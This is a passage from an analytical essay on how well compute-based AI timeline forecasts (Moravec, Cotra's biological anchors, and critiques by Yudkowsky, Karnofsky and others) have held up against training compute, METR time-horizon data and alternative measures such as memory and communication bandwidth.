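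In the discussion that followed, the researcher Mark Xu replied that each method has a range in which extra computation helps, and that new methods mostly extend the range. Paul Christiano cited data from chess, where modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the same win more than 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware therefore contributed much more to reaching the 1995 level of play. Software matters more for reaching the 2015 level, because old programs can hardly get there on any amount of hardware. The chess data support Yudkowsky's point about techniques from 2006, but also show that hardware can account for much of the progress.

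Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of Cotra's estimate. He argued that her date is a soft upper limit, because by the time developers could afford the expensive route she described, they would probably have found it or something cheaper. She didn't assume they would take that route. He had made the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He also defended Moravec's dates as impressive for a 1988 forecast if transformative AI arrives within a few decades of them.

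A soft upper limit is a more modest claim, and probably correct if scaling up models works at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stall a little beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Models descended from GPT-3 have since gone much further, so his guess looks wrong, although they are not a perfectly clean test of scaling because developers also added new kinds of training.

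### How the training forecast has done

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that Cotra's report had come close on spending and the price of computation, but that she had greatly underestimated how quickly methods would improve. She started from a measured trend for image classifiers, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months, and assumed a slower rate because she expected harder tasks to improve more slowly. Her rate amounted to gains of about 30% a year, while data collected by Epoch AI implied a threefold gain each year.

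Growth in *effective computation* is the growth in computation multiplied by the gain from better methods. Cotra's inputs implied 3.6-fold growth a year, while the measured figure was 10.7-fold. Methods accounted for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Effective computation has to grow 10^10-fold from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to reach 10^33 FLOP, which takes 18 years at 3.6-fold a year and just under ten at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2038 because she also allowed for much larger requirements and expected spending to slow down after 2025.

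John Crox made a similar correction to a later version of the model and got a date of about 2030. Alexander counts this in the method's favour, since changing a couple of inputs gives the answer many forecasters now prefer. This is weak support, because a forecast is easy to fix once you know which input was wrong, and the other forecasters in 2026 could also be wrong.

His earlier test of the model had not revealed the problem. In 2022 he changed several of Cotra's inputs at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He assumed that methods would improve faster, but also that the price of computation would fall more slowly and developers would spend less. The first change moved the median earlier and the other two moved it later, so the model looked stable even though it was very sensitive to one of them.

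The brain estimate has little effect on the forecast date. A tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by about one year if computing power grows 10.7-fold a year, and by less than two years at the slower rate. Cotra's forecast was wrong mostly because of an input unrelated to biology.

### Training computation and ability in 2026

Over several years, AI systems trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, and GPT-4 was far better at nearly everything. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, is more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, even though Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train. The rough figures are 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5.

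METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Even after a later correction that lowered recent results by up to 20%, the horizon grew about fiftyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while training computation grew two and a half times.

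Better methods explain some of this. OpenAI also trained the newer model to reason at length before answering, which moves part of the computation from training to use. Alexander sees a bend in the trend of METR's results around 2024, when this became common, but he doesn't think it was the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. His view seems too generous to Cotra's framework, because a forecaster who tracked only training runs would have missed one of the main ways AI improved.

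In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but warned that its test tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably. The best systems can therefore do many software tasks that take a skilled person two working days, though they may fail half the time on tasks that long. As of October 2026, they can also solve mathematics problems that almost no one can solve, but companies still rely on people to choose goals and to rescue long projects that go wrong.

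AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a practical milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's model still uses effective computation, but it estimates how much is needed from METR's measurements rather than from the brain.

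### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated?

A large amount of processing power seems necessary. Every system that writes good prose or recognises photographs well needs far more than researchers had in the 1970s, and decades of work on slower machines produced nothing comparable. McCarthy was probably wrong to doubt this, although nobody can rule out a more efficient program.

Progress in AI so far doesn't show that a machine needs as much processing power as the brain. By Erdil's figures, one stream of text from a leading language model used only 0.5% to 5% of the reference brain's FLOP/s. Newer models may use more, and they can't do everything a person can, but a machine can hold a useful conversation with less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

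Processing power alone is clearly not sufficient to match human intelligence. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate in 2005, but no major advance in AI followed. Cotra's childhood anchor for training is the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs on the way to adulthood. GPT-4 used about 20 times that amount and GPT-4.5 used more than 100 times that amount, yet neither could do everything an adult can. Enough processing power may be sufficient once researchers have had time to find the program, but this predicts a date only with an estimate of how much time they need, and more than twenty years have passed since 2005.

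The record best supports a correlation between processing power and progress in AI that is strong over decades but weak between one model and the next. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, argued that computation deserves most of the attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. He added that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computation to experiment with, much as Moravec had expected. If so, more processing power would help cause the software improvements that accompany it. But AI also attracted much more money and talent during the same years, and the trend alone isn't enough to separate their effects from those of processing power.

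### Would another measure have done better?

A forecast based on memory would have done little better for supercomputers. The reference brain's synapses take up 10^14 bytes, and Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, had about that much memory. Supercomputers had reached the threshold for operations only three years earlier, and AI in 2008 was still far below human level.

A forecast based on matching the brain's memory would have done worse for cheap machines. At $3 per gigabyte, 10^14 bytes of memory cost $300,000, so Moravec's $1,000 computer would still be a long way off. But GPT-3's weights filled less than 1% of the reference brain's memory, and much more capable published models have needed at most a few terabytes. Such a forecast would therefore have underestimated what AI could do with much less memory than the brain.

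Measuring communication instead gives a date that better fits progress in AI. Fugaku first passed 10^14 TEPS, the reference brain's rate, in late 2020, the year of GPT-3. The match is probably a coincidence, because AI Impacts' range for the brain is wide enough to spread the date over many years, and following links through a random graph has little in common with training a language model. Grace's TEPS-based price forecast also fell far short.

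Memory and communication are more useful than processing power for predicting how many chips a known model will need and how fast it will run. The early forecasters had no such model, and they had no better way than processing power to predict when one would appear.
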